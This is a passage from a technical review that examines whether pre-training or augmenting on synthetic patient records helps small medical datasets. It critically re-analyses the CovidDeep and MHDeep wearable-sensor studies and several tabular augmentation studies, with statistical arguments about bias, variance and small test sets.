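The first term is small when the model fits the real patients. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The second term penalises the complex model when its predictions differ from the simple model's. A larger τ reduces variance, because the estimate depends less on which patients are in the sample, but increases bias if the simple model is wrong.

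In linear regression, the catalytic prior gives a form of ridge regression, a standard method that penalises squared coefficients to pull them toward zero. The catalytic prior instead pulls them toward the coefficients of the simpler model.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on data from a 3,211-person trial of a job-training programme. Their complex model had 24 parameters, and their simple one assumed that everyone in the same arm of the trial had the same chance of finding work. They estimated the programme's effect from all 3,211 people, then from random subsamples, and compared the estimates.

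| People in subsample | Mean squared error, catalytic prior | Standard (Cauchy) prior | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.722 | over 50 |
| 200 | 0.060 | 0.104 | over 50 |
| 400 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 1,600 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The catalytic prior helped a lot with 100 people but made no difference with 1,600. Even with the prior, 100 people were too few for a useful estimate, because a mean squared error of 0.141 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.38, which is larger than the effect of about 0.34.

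A catalytic prior normally uses a model clearly simpler than the target model, whereas TUTOR's labels come from a random forest, which can be flexible enough to fit chance patterns. TUTOR also has no τ. The artificial patients have full weight in the first round of training, and their final influence depends on how far the second round moves the network's weights.

Neither method adds outside knowledge. Polson and Sokolov make this point about catalytic priors, which they contrast with priors from experts. In a simulated trial of an eczema drug with 300 patients, they based a prior on published results for similar drugs. They added ten imaginary patients on placebo, one of whom responded, and ten on the highest dose, three of whom responded. This made the uncertainty intervals 3% to 6% narrower, and the extra precision came from patients in other trials.

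### Starting weights and early stopping

Pre-training can also act as a prior through the weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights step by step from their pre-trained values w₀ toward the values w* that best fit the real patients' data. If it stops early, the weights are still fairly close to w₀.

Near w*, the error on the real patients is roughly a bowl. The bowl is steep in directions that the data determines well and shallow in directions that it determines poorly. If h is the curvature in some direction and η is the step size, the share of the original distance that remains after t steps is

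(1 − ηh)^t

Another way to keep the weights near w₀ is to train to the end with a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w − w₀‖², where λ now means the strength of the penalty. The share that remains is then

λ/(h + λ)

Early stopping and the penalty have similar effects when λ = 1/(ηt). With 20 steps and η = 0.1, for example, the matching λ is 0.5. In a shallow direction with h = 0.05, early stopping moves the weights 10% of the way to w* and the penalty moves them 9%. In a steep direction with h = 1, the figures are 88% and 67%. Both methods fit the real data in directions where it is informative and otherwise keep the weights near the starting point.

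Early stopping approximates a penalty on squared distance from the starting weights w₀, which is equivalent to a normal prior centred on w₀. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) derives the link for weights that start around zero. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) extends it to linear regression on a series of tasks, where training on each task starts from the weights learned on the previous one. The link is less exact for other models. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) finds only partial connections for logistic regression, and for neural networks the quadratic loss is itself an approximation.

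The length of fine-tuning therefore plays the role of τ. Training for 200 steps instead of 20 makes the prior about ten times weaker. Developers usually stop when validation error begins to rise, and *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) points out that the validation data then directly affects the training. In a dataset like CovidDeep's, with 17 people in the validation set, the strength of the prior would depend on the data from those 17 people.

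Some of the starting weights' influence remains however long fine-tuning lasts. The influenza network in the first section had 12,901 weights and was fitted to 96 patients. Near a setting that fits all 96, their data determines at most 96 directions, so the loss is flat in at least 12,805 others and the weights do not move along them. Pre-training sets the values in those directions using the artificial patients, whereas a random start leaves them as noise. This is a good reason to expect pre-training to help when the generator and its labels are roughly right.

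Mistakes from pre-training persist in the same way. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which pre-training has given weight to irrelevant features. As long as such a weight keeps its sign, early-stopped fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to shrink it to zero, whereas an explicit penalty, the weighted lasso, would keep shrinking it.

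The problem is worse when the pre-training data comes from the same patients used for fine-tuning. The four young influenza patients in the earlier example would first cause an error in the forest, then support the same error during fine-tuning.

### Using the same patients twice

A standard Bayesian analysis takes its prior from other knowledge and updates it with the patients' data, so each patient counts once. TUTOR uses the same patients' data to determine the density, the labels and the starting weights, and then to train the network again.

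The hospital with 2 complications in 20 operations shows how this can create false confidence. The 95% confidence interval for its complication rate runs from about 1% to 32%. If an analyst draws 1,000 artificial patients from the fitted rate of 10%, about 100 will have complications. Treating these patients as real shrinks the interval to about 8% to 12%. With 100,000 artificial patients, it would be 9.8% to 10.2%.

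The hospital still has data on only 20 operations. If its true rate were 20%, it would have two complications or fewer about one time in five, so the data can't rule that rate out. Even if the true rate were exactly 10%, the supposed 95% interval would contain it less than 30% of the time. Only 29% of samples of 20 contain exactly two complications, and the others would give narrow intervals around 5%, 15% or some other wrong value.

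Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a general version of this result. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter θ. If X is the real data and S is any number of samples from a distribution fitted to it, then

I_{X,S}(θ) = I_X(θ)

Given the real records, the distribution of the artificial ones does not depend on θ. Their part of the log-likelihood is therefore a constant, which disappears when the analyst differentiates with respect to θ. Similarly, drawing more copies of real patients by resampling with replacement does not make an estimate more precise.

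The data processing inequality extends this beyond estimating parameters. Let P be the true patient population, D the real dataset and S the artificial one. If the generator depends only on D and random numbers, then

I(P; S) ≤ I(P; D)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Having both datasets doesn't help either, since I(P; D, S) = I(P; D). *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the inequality to synthetic training data and concludes that such data can help only if something from outside enters the process. Random numbers do not count, because they are unrelated to the population. A doctor who checks the artificial records would count, and so would a second dataset.

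The generator's assumptions also come from outside the data. If a developer correctly assumes that blood oxygen is normally distributed in each group of patients, the artificial records will be closer to the population than the real sample alone could make them. If the assumption is false, the records will contain an error that was not in the data. Either way, the developer could have made the same assumption without generating any patients.

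### When smoothing can still help

These results set an upper limit on how much information a dataset contains, but a network may use that information badly. Dale and colleagues say that predictive models are outside the scope of their argument and accept that synthetic data can reduce variance by steering a flexible model toward a simpler form. A network with far more weights than there are patients in its training data has high variance, so the reduction could be large.

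Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the average blood pressure in four age groups and has five patients in each. If the standard deviation within each group is 15 mmHg, each group's average has a typical error of 6.7 mmHg. The hospital adds synthetic patients from a simpler model in which all four groups have the same average, and weights them to count as much as five real patients in each group.

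Moving each estimate halfway toward the overall average reduces its random error to 4.4 mmHg but adds a bias of half the true difference between that group and the overall average. The total error falls for groups whose true average is within about 10 mmHg of the overall one, and rises for groups further away. With 50 patients per group and the same amount of smoothing, that range would shrink to about 3 mmHg. Smoothing therefore helps most when data is scarce and noisy and the simple model is close to the truth, and it should become weaker as data from real patients accumulates.

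Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, analyse this trade-off for kernel regression, a flexible method that is easier to study than a neural network. They fit a function f to N real records while pulling it toward the generator's function g:

minimise (1 − λ)/N · Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ · ‖f − g‖²

As λ rises from zero, their bound on the error first falls because the variance does, then rises because of the generator's bias. The best number of artificial records is higher when the real outcomes are noisy and lower when the generator is inaccurate. It grows roughly as N^0.75 to N^0.78, where N is the number of real records, so the best ratio of artificial to real records falls as N grows.

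They found the same U shape when they trained a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on 100 brain scans, with between 0.25 and 8 times as much synthetic data as real data. They recommend using up to about twice as much. However, they had trained their generator on many other real scans from the same source, which a hospital with only 100 scans could not do. Their theory also treats the generator as given, whereas TUTOR has to fit its generator to the same few patients.

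A generator can sometimes improve estimates without extra real data. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, trained one on 0.1 nanoseconds of a molecular simulation. Estimates from the artificial data were about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of real simulation. Adding more samples reduced the error only up to a point. The generator could not create information, but it used the short simulation more efficiently than the standard calculation did. Simulated molecules at equilibrium behave the same way throughout, so they are much easier to model than a varied group of patients.

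For tabular data, the gains over simpler methods seem to be small. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that synthetic data generated from the original dataset can smooth a model's decisions. But they cite two studies in which it did about as well as repeating real records or interpolating between them, or at most modestly better.

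## Tests on wearable-sensor data from 87 and 74 people

Of the Princeton group's two medical systems, CovidDeep provides the better evidence on synthetic pre-training, because its developers trained networks with and without synthetic data on 63 combinations of sensors. MHDeep, the mental health system, has no such comparison.

### The design of CovidDeep

Clinicians at San Matteo Hospital in Pavia, Italy, collected the data from 87 people, starting in May 2020. According to Princeton University's *An app based on Princeton research uses a smartwatch* (2022), 30 had tested negative for the virus by PCR, 30 had tested positive with symptoms, and 27 had tested positive without symptoms.

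Each person wore a smartwatch for up to an hour. It measured skin temperature, the time between heartbeats, and skin response (how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating). The clinicians measured blood oxygen and blood pressure separately and completed the questionnaire. The network had to assign each 15-second window of data to one of the three groups.

Hassantabar and colleagues also had each person's age, sex, weight, height, and smoking and drinking habits, but left these out because they might not represent the wider population. This was sensible with so few people, because if the patients with symptoms happened to be older, for example, a network could have relied on age instead of signs of illness.

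They divided the people as follows:

| | Healthy | Infected, no symptoms | Infected, with symptoms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 | 16 | 18 | 52 |
| Validation | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Test | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

All of a person's windows went into the same set, so the test measured performance on new people.

For every combination of sensors, the researchers trained one network on real data only and another that they had pre-trained on synthetic records. For 11 of the combinations, they then used grow-and-prune to add and remove connections in the pre-trained network.

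### Where the 98.1% came from

The best final network used skin response, blood oxygen, blood pressure and the questionnaire. The table shows its results at each step as shares of all 3,256 test windows or of the windows in one group. A window from an infected person counts as misclassified even if the network assigned it to the other infected group.

| | Real data only | With synthetic pre-training | After grow-and-prune |
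|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.9% | 84.8% | 98.1% |
| Healthy, misclassified | 22.5% | 14.1% | 0.8% |
| No symptoms, misclassified | 34.2% | 28.4% | 4.5% |
| With symptoms, misclassified | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pre-training on synthetic data raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, and grow-and-prune added 13.3. Hassantabar and colleagues did not test grow-and-prune without the pre-training, so grow-and-prune alone might have reached a similar accuracy.

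This best case was also unusual in that most of its gain came from grow-and-prune. Across all 11 combinations, pre-training raised the average accuracy from 80.2% to 86.1%, and grow-and-prune then raised it only to 88.0%. On the combination that had been best after pre-training (skin response, skin temperature, blood oxygen and blood pressure), grow-and-prune lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 82.3%.

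Reporting the best of 11 results makes a method look better than it is. If 11 equally accurate networks each had an 88% chance of classifying any test person correctly, independently of one another, the best score would average 17.7 out of 18 people, or 98%. The real networks shared test people and sensors, so chance probably made their scores differ less than this, but it could still explain part of the gap between 88.0% and 98.1%.

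As one precaution against this, Hassantabar and colleagues chose the size of each final network using the validation people's data and ran only that version on the test people's data. But they had already scored all 63 combinations on the test data, with and without pre-training, and picked the 11 from different ranges of accuracy.

The 98.1% accuracy also includes the easy task of identifying people with symptoms, which the questionnaire asks about. The network classified all 975 of their windows correctly, but so did a pre-trained network that used only the questionnaire and labelled everyone else healthy. It is harder to tell infected people without symptoms from healthy people, and the test set had only six of each. The final network classified 97.2% of their windows correctly. It labelled 54 windows from infected people as healthy and nine from healthy people as infected.

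In the published version of the study, by Hassantabar and colleagues, the final networks were more accurate than traditional machine-learning models on each of the same 11 combinations. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of synthetic data from that of grow-and-prune.

### Results for all 63 combinations of sensors

Pre-training raised test accuracy on 48 of the 63 combinations, made no difference on eight and lowered it on seven. The average change was a gain of 3.2 points and the median was 1.6. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 19.7.

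| Sensors | Accuracy | Healthy, misclassified | No symptoms, misclassified | With symptoms, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin response, skin temperature | 57.2% → 76.9% | 33.4% → 6.4% | 60.3% → 44.1% | 31.4% → 15.4% |
| Skin response, blood oxygen | 52.7% → 47.5% | 29.0% → 44.3% | 44.2% → 44.7% | 71.3% → 71.3% |
| Skin response, blood oxygen, blood pressure | 71.3% → 81.9% | 40.7% → 23.1% | 37.1% → 4.1% | 5.2% → 29.8% |
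| All six kinds of data | 77.8% → 83.7% | 18.3% → 26.9% | 39.4% → 15.9% | 5.2% → 5.2% |

With skin response and blood oxygen, pre-training made the network worse, almost entirely because it misclassified more healthy people. With blood pressure added, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, but the network misclassified about 240 more windows from people with symptoms, equivalent to roughly one and a half people's recordings. With all six kinds of data, the network got better at recognising infection without symptoms and worse at recognising healthy people, changes that accuracy alone does not show.

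The 48 gains are encouraging but not independent, because every network was trained on the same 52 people and tested on the same 18. In the network that used only the questionnaire, pre-training raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.0%, a difference of 51 windows, and the share of misclassified windows from people with symptoms fell from 5.2% to zero. A person's answers are the same in every window, so this network must give all of that person's windows the same label. The whole gain therefore probably came from one person with a recording of about 13 minutes.

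The same 5.2% appears in the results of 30 of the 63 pre-trained networks, so many of them probably misclassified this same person.

### The design and results of MHDeep

For MHDeep, Hassantabar and colleagues collected sensor data from 74 adults at a psychiatric clinic in New Jersey. The clinic's professionals had diagnosed 23 with bipolar disorder, 16 with schizoaffective disorder and 10 with major depressive disorder, and the other 25 had no mental disorder. Each participant wore the same model of smartwatch and carried a phone in a front pocket for about an hour and a half while free to move around the room.

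The system used eight kinds of data. The watch measured skin response, skin temperature, the time between heartbeats and acceleration, and the phone measured acceleration, rotation, gravity and ambient temperature. A separate network for each disorder had to distinguish patients from healthy participants.

As in CovidDeep, all of a person's windows went into the same set. Hassantabar and colleagues also repeated the experiment with three different splits of the people, so the results depend less on one lucky split. The table shows the best sensor combination for each disorder, with accuracy measured on 15-second windows.

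| Disorder | Test people per division | Accuracy in the three divisions | Average | Healthy windows misclassified | Patients' windows misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizoaffective | 5 healthy, 3 patients | 90.5%, 93.3%, 87.5% | 90.4% | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Major depressive | 5 healthy, 2 patients | 88.2%, 91.2%, 82.4% | 87.3% | 6.8% | 29.3% |
| Bipolar | 5 healthy, 5 patients | 76.1%, 81.4%, 89.8% | 82.4% | 16.7% | 20.7% |

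The averages hide large differences between groups of test people. In the first division, the bipolar network misclassified 47.1% of healthy windows and 2.8% of patients' windows. In the second, these figures were 1.0% and 34.3%. A hospital couldn't tell from these results whether the network would raise too many false alarms or miss about a third of patients' windows.

Hassantabar and colleagues pre-trained every network they reported, so their results can't show whether pre-training on synthetic data helped. They also used SMOTE, which creates synthetic records at random points between real records and their near neighbours, to give patients and healthy people the same number of training windows. In the first division, the depression network trained on 7,414 windows from each group, but its six depressed patients probably supplied only about 2,300 real windows, and SMOTE created the rest.

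The evaluation had several other weaknesses:

- Hassantabar and colleagues tried 255 combinations of sensors and reported the best ones, apparently judging them by test accuracy. Small changes mattered a lot. When they added the time between heartbeats to the best combination for schizoaffective disorder, accuracy in the second division fell from 93.3% to 81.4%.
- The numbers of windows suggest that the validation people in one division were the test people in the next. This is normal in cross-validation, but the developers also chose the shape of the networks on validation people, so that choice may have suited some of the people who later counted as new.
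- The validation people were not an independent check, because the generator had also used their data.

The system diagnoses a person by taking the majority label over many windows of their data. Hassantabar and colleagues report that, with the most accurate network for each disorder, this classified 100% of people correctly for schizoaffective disorder using 40 minutes of data, 100% for depression using 16 minutes, and 90% for bipolar disorder using 22 minutes. They found these durations by increasing the amount of data until accuracy on the test people stopped rising.

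In a single split of the data, those percentages correspond to 8 of 8, 7 of 7 and 9 of 10 people. For depression, labeling everyone healthy would be right for 5 of the 7, so the perfect score depends on correctly identifying two depressed patients.

### How much a few test patients can show

The 3,256 windows in CovidDeep's test came from only 18 people, so the uncertainty around 98.1% is much larger than it would be if the windows were independent. With independent windows, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 97.6% to 98.5%.

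CovidDeep's results give accuracy by window instead of by person, but the best possible result is 18 out of 18. A network that classifies each new person correctly with probability p will get all n right with probability pⁿ. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 2.5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 18, this gives 0.815. A system that misclassifies almost one new person in five could therefore get a perfect score on this test. The table applies the same method to the other results. The result of 9 out of 10 needs a slightly longer formula that accounts for the one error.

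| Test | People classified correctly | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CovidDeep, at best | 18 of 18 | 81% |
| CovidDeep without the symptomatic group, at best | 12 of 12 | 74% |
| MHDeep, schizoaffective disorder | 8 of 8 | 63% |
| MHDeep, major depressive disorder | 7 of 7 | 59% |
| MHDeep, bipolar disorder | 9 of 10 | 55% |

To raise the lower end to 95%, a system would have to classify 72 people without a mistake.

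Even these intervals are too optimistic. They are valid only if the developers fixed the system before testing it and the test participants were a random sample of future patients. In both studies, the developers compared many versions on the same test participants. Hassantabar and colleagues also cited the single location in Italy as a reason for more validation.

### The risk of learning the room

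Ambient temperature could let MHDeep identify where or when a recording was made. If the healthy participants sat in a cooler room than the patients, or came in a different season, the network could separate the groups without learning anything about mental illness. Splitting the data by person would not prevent this, because the patients in the test set would have been recorded under the same conditions as those in the training set.

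The best combinations for schizoaffective and bipolar disorder both included ambient temperature. The best one for depression did not, and a similar combination with it had almost the same accuracy (87.1% compared with 87.3%). The depression result therefore doesn't depend on ambient temperature, but movement and skin response can also vary with the setting. For example, patients in a psychiatric unit may move less because of their medication.

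A simple check would be to train a network on ambient temperature alone. If it could identify the patients, the groups' recording conditions must have differed. Temperature alone was one of the 255 combinations that Hassantabar and colleagues tested, but they published results only for the best ones.

Skin temperature and sweating depend partly on the surroundings, but CovidDeep did not use ambient temperature. NeuTigers (2020), the company founded to sell the group's technology, described infected people without symptoms as able to stay at home and those with symptoms as needing hospital care. If the clinicians recorded these two groups in different places, part of the difference in their sensor readings could come from the setting.

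### Later validation

In August 2020, NeuTigers announced a validation study of CovidDeep and asked for volunteers. It then launched the product. Med-Tech News' *AI spin-out launches COVID-19 triage tool using wearables* gave its accuracy as "upwards of 90%", a figure from the original study in Pavia. Hassantabar and colleagues published the journal version in November 2021, still using data from the same 87 people, and stated that data collection for further validation was continuing.

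In March 2022, Princeton University reported that the researchers had validated the method in a larger field trial in France. It also said that health organisations in the United States and Algeria had tried CovidDeep on their staff, and that NeuTigers had applied to the US Food and Drug Administration for clearance. The university gave no accuracy, number of participants or publication for the French trial, so its result cannot be compared with the 98.1%. Independent figures would be especially useful because five of the study's nine authors own shares in NeuTigers.

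Li and Jha, from the same laboratory, later reused the recordings from both studies. They had data from 100 people for CovidDeep, all from the same Italian hospital, and from 72 people for MHDeep. They trained an ordinary network on the early part of the recordings from 80% of the people. They then tested it on the last part of those recordings, and on the last part of the recordings from the 20% left out of training.

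| Dataset | Same people, later windows | New people | The same "new" people, after training on their earlier windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CovidDeep (three groups) | 98.4% | 75.5% | 99.8% |
| MHDeep (four groups) | 83.3% | 13.1% | 94.2% |

MHDeep's accuracy on new people was below the 25% expected from guessing. It rose to 94.2% when the network had trained on earlier recordings of the people it was tested on, so the network had probably learned to identify individuals and output their diagnoses.

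These results do not refute the original studies. The network used neither synthetic pre-training nor grow-and-prune, distinguishing four groups is harder than distinguishing two, and one test had only about 20 new people and the other only 14. But the results show that accuracy on this kind of data can fall from 98% to 75% when a network is tested on new people, even within one hospital.

*COMFORT* (2024) compares training with and without synthetic pre-training, which MHDeep did not do, but it tests only on later windows from the same people. It used a small transformer, a type of network that processes each window as a sequence of seconds. Trained only on real data, the transformer classified 93.9% of MHDeep windows correctly. With pre-training on artificial records of healthy people, it classified between 92.7% and 93.8% correctly, depending on the fine-tuning method. A rebuilt version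 of the original MHDeep network, with synthetic pre-training and grow-and-prune, reached 89.2%.

The pre-trained transformers needed 30% to 70% of the real training data to reach their own highest accuracy, so pre-training may still help when there is less data. But in these tests, changing the type of network improved accuracy more than pre-training on artificial patients did. The researchers also removed about 5% of the test windows as poor-quality data, using a method that discards windows with high training error. This probably raised all the scores, because those windows tend to be the hardest to classify.

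## Results on small tables of patient records

CovidDeep's test set had only 18 people, too few to measure a gain of a few percentage points reliably. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a large dataset, training on a small part of it, and testing on thousands of the remaining patients. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues did this with 13 health datasets. They mixed synthetic records with real ones instead of pre-training on the synthetic records, so their results are only indirect evidence about pre-training. But they measured the effect of synthetic data much more precisely than CovidDeep did.

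### Cutting large datasets down to 50 and 350 records

The datasets cover hospital discharges, intensive care, births, drug side effects and other areas of health. Each has 6 to 20 variables and a yes/no outcome to predict. From each dataset, the researchers drew samples of 50 and 350 records to stand in for a small hospital's data. They set aside a further 10,000 real records for validation and 10,000 for testing.

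The researchers fitted seven generators to each sample. Sequential trees, a Bayesian network, a GAN and a VAE learned from the sample alone. The other three were language models, which had already learned from large amounts of text. The researchers wrote each patient's record as a sentence of column names and values, with the outcome last, and fine-tuned the language models on these sentences. To generate a new record, they gave each language model one random value and had it complete the rest.

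They added between 5 and 10,000 synthetic records to the real sample and repeated this five times for each amount. For each dataset, they picked the amount that gave the highest AUC on the validation records.

The two main classifiers were LightGBM and TabPFN. LightGBM builds gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. TabPFN is a pre-trained network that takes the hospital's records as input and needs no further training.

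The table shows the average effect of adding synthetic records. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency.

| Classifier and real records | Gain in AUC | p-value | Fall in calibration error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 50 | 0.076 | <0.001 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| Boosted trees, 350 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| TabPFN, 50 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.04 |
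| TabPFN, 350 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

Synthetic data helped boosted trees a lot with 50 records and only slightly with 350. TabPFN's AUC did not improve significantly at either size, but its calibration improved with 50 records.

The table's gains for boosted trees come from the language-model generators, which beat the other four generators by 0.021 AUC with 50 records and 0.011 with 350. Subtracting these differences leaves the other four, which learned only from the sample, with gains of about 0.056 with 50 records and −0.003 with 350. They therefore did not help boosted trees with 350 records, and the language models' small gain at that size may have come from what they had learned elsewhere.

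### Copies of real records as a control

Adding synthetic records also makes the training set larger. To separate the effect of size from that of the synthetic data, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues enlarged TabPFN's input by resampling the original records with replacement. The results were within 0.006 AUC and 0.002 calibration error of the best generator's, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers concluded that the gains came mainly from having more records, and they recommend resampling because it is simpler and doesn't introduce unrealistic patients.

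This is well supported for calibration with 50 records, where synthetic data reduced the error by 0.013 and copies reduced it by almost as much. The evidence is weaker for AUC, which did not improve significantly. A difference of 0.006 is also more than half of the 0.009 that TabPFN gained with 50 records, so the test can't show that copies and synthetic records are equally good.

Copied records add no new information, so the better calibration must come from how TabPFN uses its input. It may process the repeated records as a larger sample and so make more confident predictions, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

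The generators may also have produced near-copies of the patient records. When the researchers tuned the GAN and VAE settings on these small samples, the synthetic data became more similar to a resampled dataset. In the control, they may therefore have compared exact copies with approximate ones.

There was no such control for boosted trees, which had the largest gain. By default, LightGBM requires at least 20 records in each final group, or leaf, so a tree fitted to 50 records can have only two leaves. Adding any records, even copies, allows more detailed trees, which might improve the results. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues tuned LightGBM's settings, so this limit may not have applied in full, but only a resampling test could rule out this explanation.

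The researchers used 10,000 real validation records to choose the amount of synthetic data, which a hospital with only 50 records couldn't do. They report that ten-fold cross-validation gives similar estimates, although with 50 records each fold would have only five patients.

The control also does not show whether synthetic pre-training works, because boosted trees have no starting weights to set and TabPFN's weights did not change. Pre-training an ordinary neural network on copies of the real records would amount to training it for longer on those records. Developers could therefore run the equivalent control easily, by training a network only on real data for the same total number of steps as the pre-trained one.

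### Why an earlier study found larger gains

An earlier study, *Augmenting small tabular health data for training prognostic ensemble machine learning models* (Liu, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025), found larger gains for boosted trees. The two studies share several authors. The first part of the earlier study used the same 13 datasets and the four generators that learn only from the sample, and tested 40 sample sizes from 20 to 50,000 records. Adding synthetic data raised AUC by more than 0.1 for some small samples, but raised it only slightly or lowered it for large ones.

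In the preprint of this study, Liu and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability p that synthetic data would help:

logit(p) = 6.75 − 0.0000479·n − 0.0494·b + 0.000512·k − 7.63·A

Here n is the number of real records, b is the ratio of the more common outcome to the less common one, and A is the AUC without synthetic data. The complexity measure k is the number of numerical variables plus, for each categorical variable, one less than its number of categories.

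For 350 records with b = 1, k = 20 and an AUC of 0.70, the formula gives a 79% chance of a gain. With an AUC of 0.90, the chance falls to 46%. Sample size matters less. With 10,000 records and an AUC of 0.70, the chance is still 71%. The formula predicted gains with an AUC of 0.77 on datasets left out of the fitting.

According to the preprint's abstract, only datasets that met criteria for size and complexity benefited. For the journal version, the researchers used a model that accounts for correlation between results from the same dataset. A low starting AUC and a high k still predicted a gain, but sample size was no longer a significant predictor. They suggest this was because the model assumed that size had a linear effect, although their plots did not show one.

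The second part of the study used seven small clinical datasets and included a resampling control for boosted trees. The table lists the AUCs from five-fold cross-validation.

| Dataset | Records | Real data only | With synthetic records | With copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colposcopy image quality | 92 | 0.513 | 0.734 | 0.612 |
| Breast cancer, Coimbra | 116 | 0.739 | 0.872 | 0.829 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 277 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.673 |
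| Hot flashes | 360 | 0.716 | 0.767 | 0.648 |
| Thoracic surgery | 470 | 0.558 | 0.670 | 0.691 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 600 | 0.740 | 0.797 | 0.730 |
| Colorectal cancer | 700 | 0.717 | 0.778 | 0.708 |
| Average | | 0.671 | 0.766 | 0.699 |

Synthetic records raised the average AUC by 0.095, while resampled copies of real records raised it by 0.028. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater diversity of the synthetic records. They measured diversity by how many records looked like outliers compared with the real data. But on the thoracic surgery and colorectal cancer datasets, the best generator scored zero for diversity, lower than resampling, and AUC still rose by 0.112 and 0.061 respectively.

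The way they chose the results probably explains part of the difference. They tried four generators and between 7 and 1,000,000 synthetic records, then reported the combination with the highest average AUC on the test folds. They tried copies only in the amount that had worked best for the generator, so synthetic data had many more chances to score well by luck.

For breast cancer recurrence, the best amount was only 25 synthetic records, added to about 222 real ones in each training set. Adding 25 copies instead lowered the AUC by 0.041. Such a small change to the training data should have little real effect, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

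Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from the study's p-value of 0.0078 for the gain from synthetic data. This is 1/128, the smallest value the test can give with seven datasets, and it means only that AUC rose on all seven. Such a result is likely if researchers keep the best of many attempts, even when synthetic data has no effect.

Huet-Dastarac and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing the amount of synthetic data, because they used separate validation records. With 350 records, the same four types of generator then gave boosted trees no gain. Choosing on the test folds probably explains much of the difference in results, although the datasets also differed, and the seven clinical ones may have been better suited to synthetic data.

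Both studies found that boosted trees can gain a lot when samples are very small. Copies also raised the AUC on the two smallest clinical datasets, by 0.099 and 0.090, as expected from LightGBM's minimum leaf size. On four of the five larger datasets, copies lowered the AUC. To test whether generators add anything for boosted trees, researchers would have to try copies in every amount and choose the amount on separate data, as Huet-Dastarac and colleagues did for synthetic records.

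### Neural networks and Alzheimer's genetics

Unlike these two studies, *Improving cognitive impairment classification in Alzheimer's disease using tabular diffusion augmentation* (Wang and Shen, 2026) trained an ordinary neural network on an enlarged table. The data came from 542 people in a long-running Alzheimer's study, and the task was to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people. The inputs were age, education, gender and 168 genetic variants in and around *APOE*, a gene that strongly influences Alzheimer's risk.

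The researchers set aside 109 people for a final test and used the other 433 for development. In each round of cross-validation, they fitted a diffusion model to part of the training data and added 3, 5, 7 or 10 synthetic records for every real one. Data from the people in the evaluation fold did not influence the diffusion model. The table shows the average AUC for six of their eight models.

| Model | Real data only | 3 per real record | 7 per real record | 10 per real record |
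|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge logistic regression | 0.668 | 0.665 | 0.667 | 0.663 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.738 | 0.733 |
| Single network, variants as categories | 0.690 | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
| Two-branch network, variants as numbers | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.751 | 0.749 |
| Two-branch network, variants as categories | 0.738 | 0.754 | 0.781 | 0.779 |

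The two-branch networks process genetic and demographic data separately before combining them. Wang and Shen chose the best version, with seven synthetic records per real one, and evaluated it on the 109 test participants. Its AUC was 0.769, compared with 0.721 for the same network trained only on real data. The difference of 0.048 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.080. This is better evidence than the results on the seven clinical datasets, because Wang and Shen chose the network and the amount of synthetic data before using the test set. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the sampling of test participants, but not from the sampling of the 433 people used in development.

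The synthetic data was simpler than the real data. Of the 99 genetic variants that differed between people in the development group, only 35 still varied in the synthetic records. All 52 variants with a frequency below 1% became constant. This may have helped by making it harder for the network to rely on variants that only a few patients had, but a network trained this way could miss a rare variant that matters.

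Longer training is another possible explanation. Every network went through its training data 80 times in batches of 64 records. In cross-validation, that gives about 480 training steps with real data alone and about 3,500 with seven synthetic records per real one. The network trained only on real data may have stopped too early. Longer training can't explain the gains for XGBoost and CatBoost, which built 300 trees in every case.

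Wang and Shen tried resampling, but only to balance the two diagnoses, and got an AUC of 0.744. Resampling added about 115 copied records to each training set, compared with about 2,400 synthetic records, and they acknowledge that this difference prevents a fair comparison.

### Pre-training on virtual patients, then fine-tuning

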